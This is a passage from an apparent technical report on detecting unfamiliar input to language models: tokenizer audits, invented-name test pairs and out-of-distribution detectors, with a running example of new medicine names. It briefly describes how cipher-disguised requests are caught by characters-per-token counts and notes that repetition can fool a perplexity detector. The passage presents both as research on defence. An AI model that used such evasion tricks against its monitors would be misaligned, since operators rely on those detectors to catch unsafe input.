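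However, Salvin and Hingmire reused the original ratings rather than having the rewritten texts rated. They argue that if the rewriting had damaged the translations, every metric would have suffered alike, whereas COMET's correlation fell by 0.19 to 0.39 and that of BLEU and two similar scores fell by less than 0.07. This argument is weaker than it looks, because COMET started with the highest correlations and so had the most room to fall, and BERTScore, which also relies on a neural network, fell by only 0.04 to 0.06. The experiment shows that COMET's scores depend heavily on script, but not how much of the lost correlation comes from COMET and how much from the program that rewrote the text.

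As a partial remedy, Salvin and Hingmire replace each score with the one at the same rank in a common distribution. This raised the correlation across all languages and scripts together from 0.300 to 0.399. It cannot improve the correlation within a single language and script, because it doesn't change the order of the translations there. The method also assumes that the translations in every group are about equally good, and Salvin and Hingmire acknowledge that it erases any real difference between groups. This makes it a poor choice for finding hidden failures, because if a system translates worse into Gujarati, its adjusted Gujarati scores will still look as good as the rest.

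A language's similarity to a familiar one may also hide failures. *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) suggests, but does not measure, that a learned metric may overrate poor Magahi translations because it treats Magahi as the closely related Hindi.

For prescriptions, the most worrying weakness of learned metrics is in detecting wrong names and numbers. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) describes them as sometimes unreliable at this, whereas metrics that compare words or characters are sensitive to such errors. A tester can check a metric for this weakness before relying on it. *DEMETR* (2022) contains 31,000 English examples, each pairing a translation with a copy altered in exactly one respect, and covers 35 kinds of alteration. Learned metrics did much better on it overall than metrics that compare strings, but each had blind spots. A tester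 could add a test for medicines by replacing Zorvaquil with Zorvaquin in a correct translation and checking whether the score falls.

### Comparing the original text with its codes

An audit of how a system handles unfamiliar input should begin with a log, because the later checks depend on it. For each input, the log should contain the original string, the normalised text, the tokens, and the text decoded from them. It should also mark unknown tokens and single-byte tokens.

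Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, shows why a single summary figure is not enough. The study put 400 sentences in each of eleven scripts through three tokenizers. For Odia, a language of eastern India, the results were:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Unknown tokens | Single-byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 1.10 | 87.9% | 0% |
| TinyLlama | 18.02 | 0% | 93.6% |
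| MuRIL (made for Indian languages) | 1.59 | 0% | 0% |

Multilingual BERT has the fewest tokens per word because it turns almost every word into one UNK. A low count normally means a more efficient tokenizer. TinyLlama produces no unknown tokens because it spells nearly everything in bytes. Either figure alone would be misleading, but a reader would see both cases within a few lines of the log.

The log should also record where the system cuts off long inputs. TinyLlama accepts 2,048 tokens, which is about 1,528 words of English but only 91 words of Kannada. Text beyond the limit is lost, just as if it had been replaced with UNK, so if two medical letters differ only in their last paragraph, the model may receive the same input for both.

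A log shows whether the text reached the model but not whether the model used it, and Pramod did not measure accuracy on any task. The log can also miss changes made before logging starts. If the hospital's form software strips accents before the text arrives, the "original" string in the log is already coarse.

### Counting strings that share a code

With the log in hand, the tester can look for different strings that have the same code. A simple summary is

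collision rate = 1 − (distinct codes / distinct strings)

If 500 medicine names produce 380 codes, the collision rate is 24%, but the same rate could mean that 121 names have all become UNK or that 240 names have merged into 120 pairs. It is better to report how many strings share their code with another and to list the groups.

Somebody who knows the subject then has to go through the list and decide which inputs should share a code. For example, two ways of storing "é" should share one, but prednisone and prednisolone should have different codes, at least in a program that checks prescriptions.

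The count covers only strings that have already appeared, so it misses the names of future medicines. A tester can extend it by generating close variants of each string, for example by changing the last letter of a name, moving a decimal point or removing an accent. The count will always be zero for a byte-level tokenizer without normalisation, even if the model ignores the last letter of every name.

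### Breaking down the results

The next step is to break down the model's scores by how often the key string occurred in training, how many pieces the tokenizer splits it into, and what is new about it (the spelling, the name or the meaning). The tester should report scores for combinations of these categories rather than for each category alone, so that the effect of rarity is not mistaken for an effect of splitting.

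Crossing them leaves few questions in each group. Four frequency bands, three piece counts and three kinds of novelty make 36 groups, and with 20 questions in each, the margins are again around 20 points. About two of the 36 results would fall outside their 95% margins by chance, so the tester should decide in advance which comparisons matter.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so a tester usually cannot check directly whether a model has seen a string. The tester can instead count how often the string occurs in a large public collection of text, or use names that companies announced after the model's training ended. Both are imperfect substitutes, because a name missing from a public collection may still be in the training data, and a medicine often has a name in research papers long before it goes on sale.

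Such mistakes make the model look better on new strings than it is. Suppose accuracy is 90% on familiar names and 40% on new ones, as before, but 30% of the names the tester calls new were in the training data. The measured accuracy on "new" names is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, and the measured gap is 35 points instead of 50.

### Matched pairs with an invented name

Invented names avoid most of this problem. The tester writes two versions of each question that differ only in the name, one familiar and one invented. The answer must not depend on knowing the medicine. For example, the familiar version might be "The patient takes 500 mg of paracetamol twice a day. How much is that per day?" The answer is still 1,000 mg if Zorvaquil replaces paracetamol.

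Suppose 200 such pairs give these made-up results:

| | Invented name: right | Invented name: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name: right | 158 | 22 |
| Familiar name: wrong | 2 | 18 |

The model is right 180 times with familiar names and 160 times with invented ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Only the 24 pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap. If b is the number of pairs the model gets right only with the familiar name, c the number it gets right only with the invented one, and n the number of pairs, then

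gap = (b − c) / n = (22 − 2) / 200 = 10 points

margin = 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = 1.96 · √22 / 200 ≈ 4.6 points

The gap is therefore probably between 5 and 15 points. Two separate sets of 200 questions with the same accuracies would give a margin of error of 6.9 points. Pairing narrows the margin because the two versions of each question are equally hard except for any effect of the name. If the name made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 2 would occur in about one in 28,000 tests.

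This calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent, which they are not if they reuse the same few names. If the test has 20 invented names with ten questions each, the tester should work out the gap for each name and base the margin on how much those 20 gaps vary. If their standard deviation is 15 points, the margin is 7 points. With a single invented name, the result applies only to that name, however many questions there are.

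The gap may have more than one cause. The invented name may be longer than the familiar one or split into more tokens, so the tester should match the two names on length and token count, or add a third version with a rare but real name. The familiar name may also have helped the model. A model that has often seen "paracetamol" next to "500 mg" in training could get the answer right from that association rather than from the question, which it can't do with an invented name.

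A front end that replaces every unknown name with UNK can get a perfect score on this test, because "The patient takes 500 mg of UNK twice a day" still contains everything the model needs.

### Questions that depend on the difference

The last check closes that loophole with questions whose answer depends on telling two unseen strings apart, as in the earlier example of a patient allergic to one new medicine and given another. A simple version states that the blue box contains Zorvaquil and the red box contains Zorvaquin. One question asks which box contains Zorvaquil, and its partner asks the same about Zorvaquin.

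If both names become UNK, a deterministic model will get exactly one of the two questions right, and its 50% accuracy will look like guessing. The tester should therefore count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that guesses at random will then get 25% of the pairs, while a deterministic model that receives the same code for both questions will get none. A score of zero points to either the front end or a model that consistently ignores the difference between the names, and the tester can use the log to tell which.

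Doses need their own check. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) test whether a model can convert units, such as 1.23 metres to 123 centimetres. A model can't do this reliably if its front end deletes decimal points. They also test whether a model can reverse a meaningless string, such as "txpraa" to "aarpxt", which requires every letter. They report separate scores for strings whose tokens occurred in training and strings whose tokens did not.

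Reversal is a harder test than most applications need. A subword model can fail it because it has not learned which letters its tokens contain, yet still tell Zorvaquil from Zorvaquin by their last tokens. Copying a name exactly, or picking the matching one from a list, is closer to what a prescription checker does.

Passing these questions shows that the model can compare two strings in the prompt. It does not show that the model has any information about either medicine, or that it can detect when it has none. Invented names also don't test familiar words with new meanings, so the tester has to write separate questions for those. Invented-name questions become less useful once a tester publishes them, because developers may collect them as training data, and the next model may then have been trained on the name Zorvaquil.

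## Detecting unfamiliar input while a model is running

The audits in the previous section use correct answers to test a system before deployment. A running system doesn't have those answers, so it can only compute an alarm score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can come from the front end, such as a count of unknown tokens, or from the model's probabilities and hidden states. A detector that reads only the codes can't recover what a lossy mapping discarded, so most of the signals below assume the original text or a lossless encoding.

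### AUROC

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs score 9 and 6, and three familiar ones score 7, 4 and 2. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

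A detector that raised alarms at random would get 0.5. A value below 0.5 means familiar inputs tend to get higher scores than unfamiliar ones, which is worse than having no detector.

### Signals from the front end

Besides the share of UNKs, speech recognisers could use as an alarm score something they already computed, how far Katz's backoff had to shorten the context. In the newspaper example from the first section, the model uses both preceding words to predict the last word of "denied the allegations", but only one to predict the last word of "denied the offer". *Confidence metrics based on n-gram language model backoff behaviors* (Uhrik and Ward, 1997) used this signal. *Confidence measures for dialogue management in the CU Communicator system* (San-Segundo, Pellom and colleagues) combined the sequence of backoffs with other features, including the language model's score, to detect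 misrecognised words and requests outside the system's domain.

This kind of backoff reveals unfamiliar input because the program records each time it happens. A catch-all can also reveal unfamiliar input. Bouwman and Boves explain that a speech recogniser makes errors by interpreting words outside its vocabulary as in-domain speech, unless it has something like a "garbage model" to catch those words.

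Subword tokenizers give a different signal, because they cut strange text into shorter pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use this to catch requests that an attacker has disguised with a cipher. Their signal is

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits one 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. For this tokenizer, the threshold that best separated ordinary from disguised text was 2.92 characters per token. Such thresholds correctly classified more than 99% of about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, for all four tokenizers tested. Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have used the same prompts to choose and test the thresholds, but this probably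 matters little because the two groups are so far apart. The gap shrinks sharply when the ordinary text is in Chinese or Arabic, which also gets few characters per token.

The signal is much less useful for a single new name in a sentence, because the ordinary words around it raise the average. With the illustrative split from the first section, "Zorvaquil 37.5 mg" has 17 characters in seven tokens, or 2.4 per token, which is under the threshold. "The patient takes Zorvaquil 37.5 mg twice a day" has 47 characters in 13 tokens, or 3.6 per token, if each ordinary word is one token, so it passes. To find disguised text inside a normal prompt, Zychlinski and Kainan move a short window along the tokens. A window would catch Zorvaquil, but it would also flag familiar medicines, because the dose alone has only about two characters per token.

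Another signal is the rarity of a token sequence. "Zor", "va" and "quil" may each be common, but "Zor, va, quil" would never have occurred in training. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built an index of the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the RedPajama models, so that they could count any sequence of up to five tokens. One of their scores for a text is, for three-token sequences,

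score = average over t of ln [ (C(wₜ₋₂wₜ₋₁wₜ) + ε) / (C(wₜ₋₂wₜ₋₁) + ε) ]

where C is a count and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. "Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into "Man", "if" and "esto", turns up about 1.6 million times, so the split itself is no sign of unfamiliarity.

Their other score averages the raw counts, which can hide a new name. If seven sequences in a question each occur 100,000 times in the training text and three never occur, the average is 70,000. A question with ten sequences that each occur 50,000 times has a lower average, although nothing in it is new. The lowest count would distinguish the two questions. The operator needs the training text to compute either the average or the lowest count, but needs only the model's weights to list under-trained tokens.

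### Why raw probability misleads

A language model already assigns a probability to each token of its input, but an alarm triggered by low token probability can flag a familiar word and miss an unfamiliar one. Suppose a model reads "The patient is allergic to" followed by either "celery" or "Zorvamycin", an invented antibiotic. Celery is seldom mentioned in this context, so the model gives its single token a probability of 0.0005, even though the model has plenty of information about celery. The three pieces of "Zorvamycin" get 0.002, 0.3 and 0.5, because "mycin" is a common ending for antibiotics.

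The perplexity is 2,000 for "celery" and about 15 for "Zorvamycin", so an alarm based on perplexity would flag the rare word that the model can handle and miss the one it has never seen. The total probability of "Zorvamycin" is 0.0003, slightly lower than that of "celery", so total probability would rank these two correctly. But total probability falls as texts get longer, so a detector based on it would then mostly measure length.

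Raw probability can be a very poor detector of unfamiliar text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested it with Llama 2 7B in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, using long messages from online discussion groups as the familiar text. When the unfamiliar texts were short sentences from film reviews, the AUROC was 0.008, because almost every short review was more probable than almost every long message. Flagging high-probability text instead of low-probability text would raise this to 0.992, but it would lower the AUROC for longer film reviews from 0.755 to 0.245.

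Their remedy is to divide by the probability from a second model. They take a general language model and a version fine-tuned on the familiar texts, and calculate

ratio = p(text | general model) / p(text | fine-tuned model)

A high ratio means that fine-tuning has made the text less likely. Here are two made-up examples for a model fine-tuned on prescriptions:

| Text | General model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio |
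|---|---|---|---|
| A prescription with a long chemical name | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| A line from a cake recipe | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 100 |

The prescription is the less probable text under both models, but the ratio correctly picks out the recipe. In the experiments of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, the ratio raised both of the AUROCs above to 1.000. It also raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917 on a harder task, separating kinds of request to a digital assistant that were in the fine-tuning data from kinds that were not.

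The ratio did worse than raw probability on text-message spam (0.866 against 0.960). Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose, whereas the method assumes that unfamiliar input is still ordinary language. Both models give a misspelling a low probability, so much of its effect cancels out in the ratio. A new medicine name would probably cause the same problem. If both models give Zorvaquil a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the rest of the line has a ratio of 0.001, the whole line has a ratio of 0.001 and passes as an ordinary prescription.

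### Confidence, entropy and distance

Other detectors use the model's output. The simplest score for a classifier is its confidence, the probability it gives its preferred answer. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

entropy = − Σ p(k) · ln p(k), over all possible outputs k

If a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.7 and "dangerous" 0.3, the entropy is 0.61, and if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Neither measure can flag an unfamiliar input that the model misclassifies with high confidence, as RoBERTa did with "embogs" and "shogging".

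The Mahalanobis distance instead compares hidden states. For each training text, the operator averages the hidden states of all tokens into one vector. Let μ be the mean of these vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared distance of a new text with average vector z is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose the vectors have two independent components, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A text that differs from the mean by 3 in only the first component has d² = 9, while one that differs by 3 in only the second has d² = 0.09, because training texts vary much more in the second component.

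*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging a text's token vectors can remove the evidence that the text is unfamiliar. In its toy example, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses the average can't separate them. Averaging loses information as coarse backoff does, but after the model has processed the text rather than before.

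Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted ones:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · zⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²

Each wⱼ is a learned direction. The vector zⱼ is a weighted average of the text's hidden states, with more weight on those that point towards wⱼ, and μⱼ is the same kind of average over the training data. The formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance when the weights are equal and there are as many directions as the vectors have components. Unequal weights can make a few strange tokens stand out in a long text.

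### Changes of style and changes of meaning

No single detector catches every kind of unfamiliar input. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes a background shift, in which style or topic changes, from a semantic shift, in which the features that determine the answer change. A model that judges the tone of film reviews faces a background shift when it receives book reviews. A flight-booking system faces a semantic shift when it receives a request for meal vouchers.

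If s stands for the features that depend on the answer y, and b for background features that do not, then

p(y | text) ∝ p(s | y) · p(b) · p(y) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

The background term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out. A change of style therefore doesn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence, but both kinds of change affect the probability of the text, p(s) · p(b).

Arora, Huang and He compared perplexity under GPT-2 with the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier. These are some of the AUROCs:

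| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | Background | 0.95 | 0.79 |
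| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with a misspelled word | Background | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs that require reasoning about numbers | Semantic | 0.28 | 0.76 |

The first four rows follow the theory. The last two are closer to the prescription example, and perplexity does worse than chance on them. A simple classifier that had seen examples of the misspelled pairs separated them with an AUROC of 0.98, so the information needed to detect them was available. The number questions repeat much of their wording, which makes them easy to predict. Appending "and true is true" five times to a sentence lowered the AUROC of perplexity to 0.20, so an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

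*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) later found a similar division. Its detector, BLOOD, measures how smoothly a text's representation changes from one layer of the network to the next. BLOOD outperformed all the other detectors tested on a background shift, where some of them did worse than chance, but it was weak on a semantic shift.

A new medicine name can be either kind of shift, depending on the task. It may be background for a program that sorts letters by hospital department, but it is the most important part of the text for a program that checks doses. The operator therefore has to consider both the task and the text when choosing a detector.

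In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that better formulas will solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar input. A model's confidence measures whether it can choose between the answers it was trained on, and distance measures whether its features look unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a new source. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. The argument may apply less strongly to language models, because they learn to predict each string and so are more likely to need features that separate similar ones.

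### Tests on generative models

Hofmann and colleagues made the most detailed recent comparison. They took a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news articles and gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues (Samsum). Perplexity and entropy are calculated on the summary the model writes, while the other two detectors use the hidden states of the input. The last column gives the average share of unfamiliar texts that each detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar texts.

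| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Samsum | Mean AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 63% |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 56% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 40% |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5% |

Other news articles are the hardest to tell from BBC articles, and AP-OOD gains most on them. They can also cause failures. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The model may find a stock sentence like this easy to predict, which could help explain why perplexity does worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

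The results for English-to-French translation are much weaker. AP-OOD had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.77, compared with 0.72 for perplexity and 0.71 for the Mahalanobis distance on the input. At a 5% false-alarm rate, AP-OOD still missed 70% of the unfamiliar texts, and its better version missed 62% of the medical texts. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is more competitive in translation because a sentence has few correct translations, whereas an article has many good summaries, so a summariser's output is uncertain even on familiar articles.

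For systems that answer questions, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that short questions give the likelihood ratio too little to work with. They let the fine-tuned model answer first and then calculated the ratio for the answer, either by itself or given the question. The AUROCs below are for two versions of Llama 2, one fine-tuned for mathematics and one for law:

| Model | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
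|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Anyone who chose a detector by its results in mathematics would pick the one in the last column, which does far worse than chance in law. Only the ratio for the answer alone stays above 0.5 throughout.

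All these models were narrowly specialised, which makes "unfamiliar" easy to define. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) also fine-tuned LLaMA models on a particular classification task. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites that study as showing that such fine-tuning can improve detection. Hofmann and colleagues list several obstacles to detection in a general assistant. The training data are usually secret and cover almost everything, so unfamiliar test texts are hard to find. Training also has several phases with different data, so it isn't clear which of them defines "familiar". They tried AP-OOD on a small general-purpose language model, with 160 million parameters, but left large ones to future work. It is therefore still unknown how well these detectors would work on the leading systems of 2026.

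### When most alarms are false

AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and 90 of those raise an alarm. So do 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. The share of alarms that are right is

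90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = π · t / ( π · t + (1 − π) · f )

With the AP-OOD results for summaries, which look almost perfect, still only about 16% of alarms would be correct. With the results for translation, about 6% would be. For half of the alarms to be correct at t = 90%, the operator would have to reduce false alarms to 0.9% of familiar inputs. But on a ward where 20% of prescriptions contain a new medicine, 82% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

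### Novelty and error

An input can be unfamiliar without causing a mistake. When Arora, Huang and He moved their classifier from film reviews to business reviews, perplexity detected the change almost perfectly, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On the sentence pairs from RTE, detection was nearly as reliable, and accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The perplexity score therefore doesn't indicate whether accuracy has fallen.

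Most mistakes may also occur on familiar input. Of the same 10,000 inputs, 9,900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. At the accuracies from the previous section, 90% on familiar questions and 40% on unfamiliar ones, the model makes 990 mistakes on familiar inputs and 60 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag the 100 unfamiliar inputs and catch only those 60 mistakes, less than 6% of the total.

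Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested whether rarity predicts error. They had a 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model answer three sets of questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong. For questions without an accompanying passage, the counts of token sequences in the question predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6. When the answer was in a passage supplied with the question, the counts had no measurable relation to errors. The average log-probability of the model's answer was the best single predictor on all three sets.

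Adding the counts to the log-probability helped a little. On test sets where half the answers were wrong, the best accuracy at detecting wrong answers rose from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA. On NQ-Open it rose from 64.2% to 73.3%, but the standard deviations there across random splits of the data were 7 to 13 points. Rarity can even suggest that an answer is correct, because very frequent answers were often stock phrases that were wrong, while many of the rarer ones were names of real things.

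Some researchers now adapt novelty detectors to predict errors. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat next-token prediction as classification and apply detectors designed for classifiers. They report strong results on reasoning tasks, with no extra training and only one generated answer per question. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) also borrows a method from novelty detection, but notes that novelty detection allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can train a small model on one dataset and test it on another. If such a method works, it is more useful to a hospital than a novelty detector because it could also catch mistakes on familiar prescriptions, though it doesn't tell the hospital that a new medicine has arrived.

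### Responses to an alarm

After an alarm, the system can abstain, ask the user, look the string up or send the case to a person. Abstaining is the simplest. In the base-rate example there are 585 alarms, and if the familiar inputs among them are no harder than usual, the model would be wrong on about 104, or 18%. Abstaining on every alarm would therefore withhold about 480 correct answers. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 5.7 times as bad as no answer, which is easily true of a dangerous prescription and probably not of a film recommendation. For specialised systems, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest a milder version of abstaining, passing the question to a general model.

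Asking the user works best for misspellings. Only the writer can say whether "prednisolne" means prednisone or prednisolone, and answering takes a few seconds. Asking doesn't help in an unattended system, or when the user is copying a name from someone else's handwriting. The system also needs the original string, because it can't ask a sensible question about UNK.

Looking the string up in a register of medicines takes little enough computation to do after every alarm. The match has to be exact, because a search that tolerates spelling differences might return the entry for Zorvaquin when the prescription says Zorvaquil. The lookup can't resolve an ordinary word used as a new brand name, such as "harbour", unless the register already lists the brand.

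A pharmacist can handle all of these cases, but at three minutes each the 585 alarms take 29 hours, about 25 of them spent on familiar input. After so many false alarms, the pharmacist is also likely to check the next one less carefully. It makes sense to look the names up in the register first. Suppose this settles 470 of the 495 false alarms and finds entries for 40 of the 90 new names, and the system can add those entries to the model's input. The pharmacist is left with 75 cases, two thirds of them unfamiliar, which take less than four hours. The ten unfamiliar prescriptions that raised no alarm still go through unchecked.
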